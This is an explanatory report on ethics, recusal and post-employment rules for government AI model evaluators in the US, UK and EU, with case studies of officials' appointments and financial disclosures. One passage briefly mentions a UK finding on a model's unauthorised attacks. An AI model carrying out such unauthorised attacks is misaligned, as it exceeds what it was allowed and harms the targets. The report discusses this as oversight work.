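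An employee has a covered relationship with the company that employs their spouse, parent or child, but not with a company just because it employs their unmarried partner. If the couple live together, the rule still applies when a test would directly affect the partner's finances, for instance through shares in the developer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's stricter version explicitly includes domestic partners and fiancés. An evaluation body whose staff and their partners work in the same small field would do well to copy it.

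A grudge can distort a test as much as a friendship can. The rule's standard is impartiality, so it covers an engineer who left a developer in anger as well as one who left on good terms. After a year, applying the rule to a grudge depends on the engineer or a supervisor noticing that the anger has lasted.

Shared methods are harder to deal with. Someone who designed a developer's internal tests may build similar ones in government because they think those tests are best. If the developer trained its models to do well on tests of that kind, its results will look better than a rival's. This can happen even if no one acts dishonestly and the newcomer has sold every share. Recusing the newcomer from testing the old employer's models would not help, since the same methods would shape the tests of every other company's models.

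The same is true of belief in a former employer's approach to safety. The Congressional Research Service (2007) found no general federal rule against "philosophical" or "ideological" bias that an official may have from an earlier job. A note to the impartiality rule says the rule does not require employees to stay out of work because of their political, religious or moral views. This limit is reasonable because almost everyone qualified to test frontier models has opinions about how to make them safe, and a government could easily abuse the power to exclude people for their opinions. A manager can still ask someone with a different background to check the newcomer's choice of tests before the team runs them.

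## Keeping evaluators in post and their findings independent

An evaluator can follow every rule on shares and recusal and still lose the job for reasons unrelated to their work. The government can also keep an evaluator's findings from the public. Both became problems for the US centre in 2025 and 2026.

### The threat to staff on probation

New federal employees usually spend their first year on probation, when their agency can dismiss them fairly easily. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) reported that most of the US AI Safety Institute's staff were still on probation in February 2025 because the institute was so new. That month Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs very soon, and described the institute as gutted. The planned dismissals covered as many as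 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Some had already been told verbally, although officials had not settled the final number, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025).

The actual cuts were much smaller. In early March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that handle subsidies for chip manufacturing, and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). A federal court in California had recently ruled that OPM had no authority to order other agencies to fire people, but the ruling concerned other parts of government and NIST went ahead, according to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025).

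The institute's testers kept their jobs after almost two weeks of expecting to lose them. Lawfare, a website on national security law, warned that AI experts who had considered working for the administration might change their minds because the jobs were so insecure, though it is hard to know how many did.

Dismissing people because they are on probation is a particularly bad way to shrink an evaluation body, since it removes the newest recruits, including anyone who has just arrived from industry. The terms of the centre's 2026 vacancy allowed NIST to impose a trial period, which carried a similar risk.

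Insecure jobs also make conflicts of interest more likely. An engineer who may be out of work within a year has good reason to take leave from a company instead of resigning, to keep unvested shares, and to try not to annoy former colleagues.

### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but within days it chose someone else.

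The Hill reported that the White House pushed Burns out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reports that the White House intervened, and attributes this partly to White House hostility towards Anthropic.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the Commerce Department's version. The department selected Chris Fall, a scientist who had served in the first Trump administration, while Burns was still being onboarded. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

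The two versions differ on whether Burns had started the job but are otherwise compatible. The department praised Fall's scientific leadership but did not say why it had changed its mind about Burns. Pressure from the White House would explain the change. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply-chain risk, but the evidence that this dispute motivated the White House is second-hand.

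Burns could well have faced legal restrictions too, if he still owned Anthropic shares or had left the company within the past year. Recusal would have been awkward for a director, because somebody else would have had to make decisions about one of the most important developers. But those restrictions limit what an official may work on and do not bar anyone from the job. Neither Mitchell nor Transformer mentions an unresolved conflict of interest as the reason for the change.

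A political objection to a former employer is much harder to resolve. Burns could sell shares but not change where he had worked, and a waiting period, however long, might not have satisfied the White House. The administration does not object to industry backgrounds in general. Its science director, Michael Kratsios, used to work at Scale AI.

The administration can reasonably argue that a president may want a centre director he trusts, since the director deals with AI companies on the government's behalf. During a dispute with Anthropic, the company's competitors might also have doubted the neutrality of a director who had just worked there. These arguments are much weaker for the engineers who run the tests. Excluding people from whichever company is out of favour would deprive the centre of those who know that company's models best. The remaining staff might also worry about what would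 happen to them if they gave Anthropic a good result.

Neither Mitchell nor Transformer reports what Burns gave up to take the job, but someone who resigns from a company first can lose a lot. The engineer in the earlier example would normally have forfeited $240,000 of shares, while four days' pay on a federal base salary of $163,000 is about $2,500. Before resigning, a candidate for a senior post should find out whether the White House has approved the appointment, even if the department has already made an offer.

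### Chris Fall and the acting director

Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that Fall had led the Energy Department's Office of Science, worked on defence programmes in the White House science office and served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research. None of the posts Johnson lists was at an AI company.

Fall had little influence despite a background in government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic took them offline. The department lifted the controls about two weeks later. Fall's office seems to have tested the models days before they went offline, but Transformer concludes that the results had little effect on the decision. Those with more influence included the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders.

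At the time, several officials were competing to direct AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes Fall holding technical meetings in Washington while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed access to the models abroad. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was holding his own technical meetings and thought the Treasury had become too involved.

Fall resigned in July, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. The department's April statement, as Mitchell quotes it, called Fall the centre's next director and did not say the appointment was temporary. The department has not explained why he left.

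Arvind Raman took over as the centre's acting director three weeks after being sworn in as director of NIST. In early November Raman still held both jobs, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Someone who also runs NIST can give the centre only part of their time, and staff cannot know whether the next permanent director will share Raman's priorities.

### The halt in published reports

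In June 2026, administration officials, including Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre was expected to continue testing models and working with other agencies.

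The executive order also moved some of the most sensitive testing elsewhere by making the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly responsible for the classified cyber tests. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do work that the centre already did. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the cybersecurity agency had already lost a third of its staff.

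Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, supported the NSA's involvement but asked Cairncross and Kratsios in a letter to let the centre publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and pointed to the centre's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

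The pause was not quite total, since the joint assessment of Kimi K3 dates from July, after the instruction. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so the assessment is little evidence of whether the centre could publish a result that an American developer would not welcome.

There are good reasons to keep some findings secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker, and a company may need time to fix the weakness. But the centre could publish the overall result, the length of the test and the main caveats without the prompts and attack methods. The UK institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks.

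The dispute over Anthropic's models shows what the public loses when evaluators' findings go unpublished. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, Anthropic announced that the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company was summarising a government judgement of its own product, and the centre had by then stopped publishing its assessments. The summary may have been accurate, but outsiders needed the centre's report to check it and to see whether the testers had attached any caveats.

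### Who the evaluators answer to

The centre still formally reports directly to the NIST director, according to NIST's careers page. But around April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it, according to a senior Commerce official cited by The Information. The three senior officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House were to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, Reuters reported in October. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions about AI.

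In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. It is unclear whether this arrangement was part of the planned move or a substitute for it. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

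Critics worry the White House could politicise the centre's work, or have findings changed or toned down to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could run such institutions. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

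The export-control dispute somewhat supports the second view, because the centre had little influence on the decision while it was formally under Commerce. Being closer to the White House might at least get its results read in time. But an official who wants to restrict or release a model also has a reason to want a particular result. None of these reports describes anyone changing a finding, although White House officials did help to stop publication and so have already influenced what the public learns. An informal arrangement adds to the problem because it may leave no record of who asked for what.

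The centre may also be getting smaller. The Associated Press reports that staff have left, and none of the centre's six teams was hiring at the end of September. NIST's careers page gives no reason for the hiring halt. The Applied Systems team still took part in a research associateship programme run through the National Academies, with application rounds in February and August.

Recusals are harder to cover when a team loses staff. In the earlier example, seven people on a ten-person team were free to test Developer A's model. If three of them left and nobody replaced them, only four could test it.

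### The British comparison

The UK institute has been more stable. Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving stayed through the change of government in July 2024. But in early 2025 the government renamed the institute and dropped bias and disinformation from its work. The institute has also had an interim director, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, who was appointed in September 2025, according to Transformer.

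Pay probably explains little of the difference, since senior specialists can earn roughly the same at either body. Size may matter more. By Transformer's count, the British body has more than three times as many staff, so it can lose someone without losing most of a team.

The UK institute also seems to have more influence than the US centre. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. This evidence is imperfect, since American testers may have passed on findings that the companies could not publish.

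The British institute is close to politicians, and a critic could also object to Leung's double role there and in Downing Street. But the government announced that role, and the institute continued to publish findings about particular models, so outsiders have a better chance of noticing if political pressure starts to affect its work.

### What a law could protect

In late June 2026 the House Science Committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put the US centre's role into law, raise its authorised funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer argues that a basis in law would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it attract staff.

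As Transformer describes it, the bill would mostly let the centre continue its current work with more stability. That would not necessarily have helped Burns, or the probationary staff in 2025, because staff can still be easy to dismiss when the law protects their office. To protect evaluators, Congress or the department would have to limit dismissals during probation to poor performance or misconduct. It would also help to have a settled chain of command, in which one named official receives the findings and any request to change them is recorded in writing.

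A duty to publish would probably do the most to protect the centre's independence. This duty could require the centre to release a short summary of every completed test by a fixed date, state what it left out for security reasons, and report how many staff stayed out of the test because of industry ties. Outsiders could then compare how the centre treats different companies over time, including before and after a change of director.

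The main risk is that developers might refuse to submit models if they expect bad publicity. Britain's experience suggests this risk is manageable. OpenAI gave the UK institute access to GPT-6 Astra before its release, even though the institute regularly publishes unflattering results.

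## Leaving government for a company

Suppose an evaluator at the US centre is halfway through testing a developer's new model when a manager at the developer writes to ask if they would consider a job there. Whether the evaluator can finish the test depends on how they word their reply.

### Stepping aside once job talks start

Under *Title 5* of the Code of Federal Regulations, a federal employee is "seeking employment" as soon as they answer a company's message about a possible job with anything other than a rejection, even if nobody has mentioned a salary. From then on, they must stay out of any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect the company's finances. In one of the regulation's examples, a contractor's head of accounting asks a visiting Defense Department auditor if they might be interested in leaving government. The auditor begins seeking employment by asking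 what the work would involve.

An employee who says they can't talk about a job until their current project ends, but would like to then, has already started seeking employment, because putting off the conversation doesn't count as rejecting it. Someone who replies that they are not talking to anyone about jobs until they leave government has rejected the approach, so an evaluator who wants to finish the test is better off giving that reply. Having a profile on a networking site or ignoring a recruiter's emails does not count as seeking employment. Sending a company an unsolicited CV does, but only for two months if the company shows no interest.

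The closest parallel to model testing is a Food and Drug Administration employee who is reviewing a company's new drug when the company writes to them about a job. The reviewer must stop working on the application once they send any reply that doesn't rule out the job. They may also need to tell colleagues they have withdrawn, so that nobody asks for their advice on it.

This rule covers more work than the one-year rule for newcomers, which does not apply to industry-wide standards. In another example, an official drafting general criteria for drug research has to stop that work when they begin job talks with one pharmaceutical company. An evaluator in talks with a frontier developer would probably have to stop writing a testing standard for frontier developers too. Someone interviewing at three of the five developers in the earlier ten-person example would have little testing left to do.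 When a job search rules out that much of a person's work, the agency can let them take leave.

The rule's weakness is that it may leave no record. Officials who file public financial reports must notify an ethics official in writing within three business days of starting job negotiations. The evaluators the US centre sought in 2026 were to file confidential reports, so this requirement probably would not apply to them. They would have to tell someone about a job search only if that was necessary to keep them off a piece of work. But supervisors can require written recusals, and an evaluation body could ask its testers to report every job approach from a company whose models they test.

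If the talks fail, the evaluator may not be able to go straight back to the test. The agency can extend the recusal if a reasonable person might doubt that the evaluator would be fair to a company that had just turned them down.

### What US law forbids after the move

The main American law on what officials do after leaving is § 207 of Title 18. According to *18 U.S.C. § 207*, an archived guide from the Office of Government Ethics, none of its seven restrictions stops anyone from accepting a job with any employer. They limit what a former official may do for that employer. As the U.S. Code sets them out, three of them matter most to an evaluator:

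| Length | Who it covers | What they may not do for a new employer |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | All former executive-branch employees | Try to influence a federal agency or court on a matter with specific parties that they worked on personally and substantially |
| Two years | All former executive-branch employees | Do the same on matters that were pending under their official responsibility in their last year, even if they did no work on them |
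| One year | Senior staff | Ask their former department for official action on any matter |

The permanent bar would probably apply to an evaluator's test of a particular model. The evaluator could then never call the centre on the developer's behalf to argue that the centre's report on that model was too harsh. It is less clear whether a test of the developer's next model would be a new matter, especially if one agreement covers both, so it is worth asking an ethics official before leaving. Like the one-year rule for newcomers, the permanent and two-year bars do not cover industry-wide standards.

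The two-year bar matters more to managers because it covers matters they were responsible for but didn't work on themselves. The head of a cyber team, for example, is responsible for tests that other people ran. A tester who supervises nobody is responsible for few matters beyond their own work.

The one-year bar does not cover most testers because it generally applies only to people with a base salary of at least 86.5% of level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials. That threshold was about $195,000 in 2025, while the maximum for the highest general grade was $163,000. The bar also covers people whom a company lends to an agency under one statutory exchange programme, whatever their pay. For a year after the exchange, those people may not represent a client on a contract with the agency or help someone else do so.

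An exception lets former officials give the government purely scientific or technical information, if they follow procedures that the agency accepts. A former evaluator could therefore explain to the centre how to run their new employer's model. They would need to be careful, because explaining how a safeguard works can easily turn into arguing that it works well enough.

All three bars allow a former evaluator to help the developer behind the scenes. The evaluator could join the developer immediately, prepare its next model for government testing and advise on its response to the centre's last report, provided that someone else deals with the centre. The Federal Trade Commission's *Rules of Practice* (2026) acknowledges that § 207 does not address this kind of help, or a former employee's knowledge of non-public information. The commission considered further restrictions unnecessary, citing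 as an example lawyers' professional rules, which generally forbid lawyers from working behind the scenes on matters they handled in government. Engineers have no equivalent rules, so most evaluators would not be restricted in this way.

### What an evaluator takes along

A former evaluator's knowledge may be worth more to a developer than their contacts. British practice offers a fairly clear way to separate secrets from skill. It defines privileged information as official information that someone had access to because of their job and that is not public. Former officials may never use it, but they may use the skills and experience they gained in government. Applied to model testing, the line falls roughly here:

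| What the evaluator knows | Secret or skill | How a developer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished test questions and scoring guides | Secret | To train a model to do well on the test |
| Rivals' unreleased results and weaknesses | Secret | To time a release or choose where to compete |
| Unpublished thresholds for a worrying result | Secret | To aim just below them |
| How evaluators generally set thresholds and weigh risks | Mostly skill | To predict what testers will ask for |
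| General ways to draw out a model's full abilities | Skill | To improve its own safety tests |

In the United States, classified results stay classified after someone leaves, and trade secret law can protect confidential details that a rival gave the centre. The legal status of unclassified government material, such as a private set of test questions, is less clear, so an evaluation body would be wise to have staff sign an agreement that names it.

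Even a clear secrecy rule is hard to enforce, because people can use what they know without disclosing it. A former tester may remember where a model from a competitor of their new employer got stuck in a simulated cyberattack. They can suggest that their new colleagues work on that skill without saying why, and the suggestion will sound like ordinary expertise. The evaluation body can replace the test questions the tester knew, but it can only wait for the competitor's results to go out of date.

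### The British rules and who runs them

The UK goes further than § 207 because officials may need permission before they take a job. The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* cover all civil servants, including those on fixed-term contracts. Someone who needs approval should not accept or announce a job until they have it. The rules are meant to stop officials from favouring a possible future employer, former officials from exploiting their contacts or sensitive information, and companies from gaining an improper advantage by hiring them.

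The process depends on grade. Officials at director general level and above must apply for permission to take any new job within two years of leaving. Other members of the senior civil service are also covered for two years, but need to apply only if their case meets one of several conditions. The same applies to more junior staff for one year, which a department can exceptionally extend to two for a particular role.

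An evaluator who moves to a company whose model they tested would almost certainly have to apply for approval. Any official dealings with the company in the last two years trigger this requirement. Access to its competitors' sensitive commercial information also does, so someone who had tested only Google's models might still need approval to join OpenAI.

The department can approve the job, attach conditions lasting up to two years from the person's last day, or impose a waiting period. Guidance on the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* says that if conditions or a delay can't deal with the risk from commercially sensitive information, the applicant will be advised not to take the job. It also says that people are expected not to work in a sector for which they had regulatory or commercial responsibility, with some exceptions. The UK institute has no regulatory power, so it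 isn't clear that this expectation applies to its testers. Returning to a former career counts in an applicant's favour, which helps an engineer who came from industry.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised ministers and the most senior officials on these moves until it closed on 13 October 2025, according to *ACOBA's closure* (2025), a government notice. Former ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and the most senior officials apply to the Civil Service Commission, which also regulates civil service recruitment.

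The change made less difference to ordinary evaluators, because departments still handle the vast majority of applications themselves (Stuart, 2025, *Advising on exits*). But the Civil Service Commission now checks how they do it. Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*, reports that its first audits of applications below director general were to cover 20 ministerial departments and look for inconsistencies. In November 2026 the commission also published a review of the rules for senior officials and special advisers, with recommendations for modernising them.

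The Business Appointment Rules have little force once someone has left government. *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026) describes a July 2026 report by the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, which said that critics call the rules "toothless". Legal experts had concluded that the government could not enforce them without criminal penalties. The Commission recommended exploring sanctions, including some against employers, and publishing a central register of serious breaches.

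### Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic

In one of its last letters, in September 2025, Britain's ACOBA advised Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, on becoming a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. Sunak planned to give the pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) first considers whether Sunak's job at Anthropic could look like a reward. Sunak had promoted AI policy heavily, hosted the 2023 AI Safety Summit and launched the UK institute. But he had met Anthropic only once in a small setting, at a round table with other companies, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to the company. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward.

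The committee worried more about information and influence. A prime minister sees sensitive material on almost everything, and Anthropic had a strong interest in how Britain would regulate AI. If Sunak approached the government on the company's behalf, it would look like lobbying, whatever he intended.

The 14 months since Sunak left office counted in his favour. The committee noted that the government had changed, that the economic and geopolitical climate had shifted, and that AI moves quickly, so what he knew was probably less current. But it could not be sure that everything he had learned was obsolete. It therefore treated the gap as a reason to allow the job with limits, and set five conditions:

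- never to use privileged information
- not to lobby the UK government for Anthropic, or use government contacts to help it
- not to advise Anthropic on bids or contracts relating to the UK government's work
- to advise only on strategy, the world economy and geopolitics, and to avoid matters that conflict with his time as prime minister
- not to initiate any contact with the UK government on Anthropic's behalf.

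All but the first condition lasted two years from the day Sunak left office. Fourteen months had already passed, so these limits applied for only about ten months, ending in July 2026. Anthropic agreed to them in writing and said that other staff would deal with the government.

A tester moving to Anthropic would in some ways raise harder questions than Sunak did. They might have dealt with the company every week, seen its competitors' unreleased results, and left government the day before. Yet the rules are generally lighter for technical staff. *Business Appointment Rules for ministers* requires former ministers like Sunak to seek advice on every job for two years. Testers need to apply only if they meet one of the triggers, and their own department decides.

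### The terms for technical staff

The closest published British case is James Lowe, former head of AI engineering at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the UK institute's parent department. Lowe left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day, according to DSIT. The department imposed no waiting period or lobbying ban. It told Lowe, while still in government, to stay out of commercial discussions that might involve Anthropic. It also told Lowe not to use privileged information and to check the rules before taking any other job in the next two years.

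Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, faced stricter terms when she joined Anthropic's external affairs team in March 2025, 18 days after leaving government. She had to withdraw from live policy discussions immediately and avoid contact with the government for three months. For a year, she could not lobby for policies that would particularly benefit Anthropic. She could still work on the company's recent agreement with the government.

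The difference makes sense if the main danger is lobbying, since an engineer seldom asks ministers for anything, but less sense if the danger is what the person knows. DSIT's entry on Lowe doesn't mention any testing of Anthropic's or its competitors' models, so the light terms may have been reasonable, but they would be too light for someone who had just spent a year testing those models.

Lobbying bans vary even among engineers. Liam Wilkinson, the department's head of AI incubation, got a one-year lobbying ban in 2026 when he left for an engineering job at the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation (DSIT, 2026). The institute's policy work may explain the ban, but the published entry gives no reasons.

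Other British decisions show that conditions can cover behind-the-scenes work. The competition regulator, CMA (2026), told a departing legal director that for two years he would need its consent to work on any matter he had been involved in there. The Civil Service Commission's *Advice Letter Michael Potter Advisory Board Member UKAI* (2026) bars a former government chief digital officer, for two years after leaving, from advising an AI trade body on policies he had a material role in developing. A similar condition could stop an evaluator from helping a developer prepare for tests the evaluator had designed.

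Outsiders will not see most of these decisions about evaluators. Departments publish outcomes for the senior civil service, but the rules do not require them to do so for lower grades.

### The European Union's rule

Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations requires people who leave the EU's AI Office to tell their former institution before taking up any new work, paid or unpaid, for two years. If the work relates to what they did in their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. It has 30 working days to answer, and silence counts as consent. Senior officials generally may not lobby their former colleagues for a year on matters they were responsible for. Article 16 also covers temporary staff, and the AI Office hires many of its specialists on fixed-term contracts. Former staff have a separate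 duty not to disclose non-public information. On paper, the EU has more power than the United States to stop an evaluator from joining a company they tested.

### Would longer bans help?

A longer ban on joining AI companies would protect secrets while they are most valuable. A rival's unreleased results may be valuable for a few months and nearly worthless after the model comes out. If a former prime minister's knowledge was noticeably more out of date after 14 months, a tester's would be much more out of date after even six. A ban could also reduce the temptation to please a future employer, because an evaluator who can't join a developer for two years has less to gain from a lenient report on its model today.

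That second benefit is less certain, because an evaluator who plans to stay in government for years might still hope for a job once the ban ends. If the ban covered only the companies whose models they tested, evaluators could also try to impress a competitor by being harsh. Preventing that would require a ban on joining any company in the industry.

Such a ban would be very expensive for people from industry. Suppose an engineer spends two years in government on a base salary of $163,000, then has to wait a year, unpaid, before returning. Their pay would average about $109,000 a year over the three years, while Scale AI's advert for an evaluation engineer started at $179,400, plus shares. The engineer's skills would also become dated during the wait. Many would reasonably decide not to join the government, and the evaluation body would miss out on the expertise it wanted.

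The Federal Trade Commission scrapped its own stricter rules for former staff in September 2026, saying they had made it harder to recruit specialists such as economists and technologists, who would not face similar restrictions at other agencies. It offered no hiring figures, but the concern is plausible, especially when one agency is stricter than the rest. The Ethics and Integrity Commission has similarly warned that a legally enforceable system could deter talented people from joining the British civil service.

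Paying people while they wait would remove much of the cost to them. Under the British rules, departments should first look for other government work for the person, and can pay compensation if there is none. At the UK institute's advertised salaries, six months' pay would be between £32,500 and £72,500 per person. Even if ten people on the top salary left every year, this would cost £725,000, about 1% of the institute's annual funding. That seems a modest price for keeping recent secrets from competitors, although it would not make up for the lost shares.

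A narrower ban could also close the gap in § 207 without keeping anyone out of work. The statute already bars former officials, for one year, from using certain non-public information to advise anyone on a trade or treaty negotiation they worked on, even in private. Congress could write a similar rule for model tests, so that a former evaluator could join a developer but not help it prepare for tests they had worked on. Outsiders would struggle to detect a breach, so the company should have to confirm the limits in writing, as Anthropic did for Sunak.

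However long the restrictions last, recruits need to know the terms before they give up a job in industry. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, proposes writing the restrictions into civil servants' contracts so that both sides know them in advance. An engineer could then weigh a six-month wait along with the salary, and would have less reason to feel cheated by it when leaving.

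## Checking a move from the outside

Even when an official knows the restrictions in advance, someone has to check that the official follows them. Inside government, ethics officials do this. Journalists, legislators and companies whose models are being tested can also do part of the checking, at least for senior American officials, because many of those officials' papers are public.

### The five steps

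1. Establish when the person left the company and when they joined the government. The one-year impartiality rule runs from the day they left. Use at least two sources, since official forms contain mistakes.
2. Find the public disclosure form, Form 278e. Senior officials file it when they start, every year after that, and when they leave. They list outside jobs, assets worth more than $1,000, most debts above $10,000 and any continuing arrangement with a former employer. They give most values as ranges. A separate form, 278-T, covers trades above $1,000 soon after they happen. The public can inspect the annual reports for six years, according to GAO's *Federal Financial Disclosure Program*, a review by Congress's auditor.
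3. Find the ethics agreement. This is a letter in which someone nominated for a Senate-confirmed post promises to resign from certain positions, sell certain assets or stay out of certain work. They must later certify that they have done so.
4. Look for waivers. If none is online, ask the agency for a copy, as the Campaign Legal Center (2025), a watchdog group, asked the Commerce Department. The group put the number of conflict-of-interest waivers across government at about 155 in the administration's first six months.
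5. Compare the companies named in these papers with the official's contracts, tests, rules and meetings.

The papers can change, so the date of each one matters. On 9 July 2025 the Campaign Legal Center complained that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had not publicly certified the sales he had promised to make within 90 days of his confirmation. Six days later, a letter to the Office of Government Ethics (2025) enclosed an amendment that let him keep three of the holdings. It is unclear whether the complaint prompted the change. Anyone who then read only the original agreement would have been wrong about what he had to sell.

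### Michael Kratsios's Scale AI holdings

Kratsios's forms show why the dates need checking. One part lists him as managing director of Scale AI from March 2021 to January 2025, which fits the career history he gave the Senate Commerce Committee. Another part gives his last day there as 17 January 2021, two months before he started. The year should almost certainly be 2025. Someone who relied on the 2021 date would think his one-year bar had expired long before he returned to government, but it should have lasted until January 2026. Two ethics officials certified his 2026 report with the mistake still in it.

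His first disclosure, which ProPublica has posted, lists vested Scale AI stock options worth between $1 million and $5 million. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, and Kratsios had seven years to use these. He forfeited his unvested options when he left. He also listed Scale AI shares in the same range, so his declared stake in the company was worth between $2 million and $10 million. He reported capital gains of $1 million to $5 million on the shares.

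His *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2026), signed in June 2026, no longer listed the options and shares. The only items left from Scale AI were $21,953 in pay, a retirement account and a health savings account. His largest bank account had meanwhile risen from the $1–5 million range to the $5–25 million range.

The obvious explanation is that he sold his stake, but neither report gives a date, buyer or price. The transactions section of the 2026 report is marked "None". ProPublica's list of his trades, which includes the separate trading reports, has dozens of entries, all for investment funds. Bitcoin and Coinbase shares that he and his spouse had declared also disappeared without a listed sale, which suggests a common and possibly innocent cause, such as sales made before he had to report trades. But the form is supposed to include any asset that produced more than $200 of income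 during the year, so a profitable sale in 2025 should normally have resulted in an entry.

None of this shows that Kratsios broke a rule. An ethics official at his agency concluded that he was complying with the law, and the Office of Government Ethics certified the report. But without a sale date, outsiders can't tell which official work he did while he still held his stake in Scale AI. Two other documents could help. His ethics agreement should state what he promised to do with the stake, and a certificate of divestiture, if he asked for one, would list what he planned to sell.

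The Revolving Door Project lists Kratsios's main work in office, including co-writing the AI Action Plan and helping to introduce the Genesis Mission, which feeds government scientific data into AI models. The Action Plan covers subjects from data-centre permits to chip exports, so it was probably too broad for § 208 to apply, even if he still held the options when he co-wrote it. He would have been barred from working on Scale AI's Pentagon contracts, but there is no evidence that he did. The company joined the Tech Force only in June 2026, after his one-year bar should have ended.

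An easier way for senators to find out about the options was to ask Kratsios before they voted on his nomination. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell asked several questions about Scale AI's treatment of its contract workers. Senator Brian Schatz asked how Kratsios would protect federal research from conflicts of interest among members of the administration. Kratsios replied that he would uphold the guidelines and promote transparency. None of the written questions mentioned his options.

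### Ethan Klein's ethics agreement

Klein's papers are much simpler. In the agreement he signed on 20 May 2025, published by the Office of Government Ethics (2025), he confirmed that he had resigned from Scale AI, Stanford University and the investment bank Lazard. He promised that, for a year after leaving each one, he would stay out of any matter in which it was a party or represented a party, unless an ethics official authorised him to take part. During that year he could not have helped award Scale AI a contract without authorisation, but he could have worked on general AI policy that affected the company.

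The agreement doesn't give the dates of Klein's resignations, so a reader also needs his disclosure form. His internship at Scale AI ended in January 2025, which meant the bar ended in January 2026. It covered only about his first month as chief technology officer, a job he started in December 2025. The bar for Lazard, where he worked in the summer of 2024, expired before he took the job.

Klein separately promised to stay out of matters involving Maxar Technologies, a satellite-imagery company, for as long as it employs his spouse. The company agreed not to pay his spouse in shares.

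The agreement has no section on Scale AI shares because Klein did not declare any. His form, as posted by ProPublica, lists no income from the company either. It lists a family trust with stakes in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, each worth between $1,001 and $15,000. Any one of these could fall under the $15,000 exemption, but several together might exceed it. Klein promised to track the value of any holding for which he relied on an exemption.

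### Why the testers' forms are out of reach

Kratsios and Klein file public financial disclosures because of their rank. According to GAO, the public form is for people in listed senior posts, those above grade GS-15, and those whose basic pay is at least 120% of the minimum for that grade, or about $148,000 in 2024. NIST has its own pay system, so a few of the best-paid evaluators might earn enough to have to file publicly. But the evaluators the US centre tried to hire in 2026 were to file confidentially.

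Confidential filers use Form 450, which goes to their agency's ethics officials and is not open to the public. Agencies require it from less senior staff who exercise significant judgement over matters such as contracts, or over decisions that directly affect a company's finances. They can exempt people whose work is closely supervised and reviewed, so a junior tester might not have to file. In 2023, federal employees filed about 29,000 public reports and more than 420,000 confidential ones.

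Form 450 also contains less information. Filers list their shares but generally not what the shares are worth, even though the exemption for small holdings depends on that value. An ethics official who sees Nvidia on an evaluator's form has to ask how much the evaluator owns.

The Commerce Department, which includes the US centre, had 727 public filers and 14,961 confidential filers in 2025, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Review* (2026). In a sample of 40 confidential reports from new filers, 27 arrived on time and ethics officials reviewed 30 within the required 60 days. The department blamed staff departures, late notices from its personnel offices and a government shutdown. Even if everyone meets the deadlines, up to 90 days can pass between a newcomer's first day and the end of the review, which is long enough for an evaluator to finish several tests.

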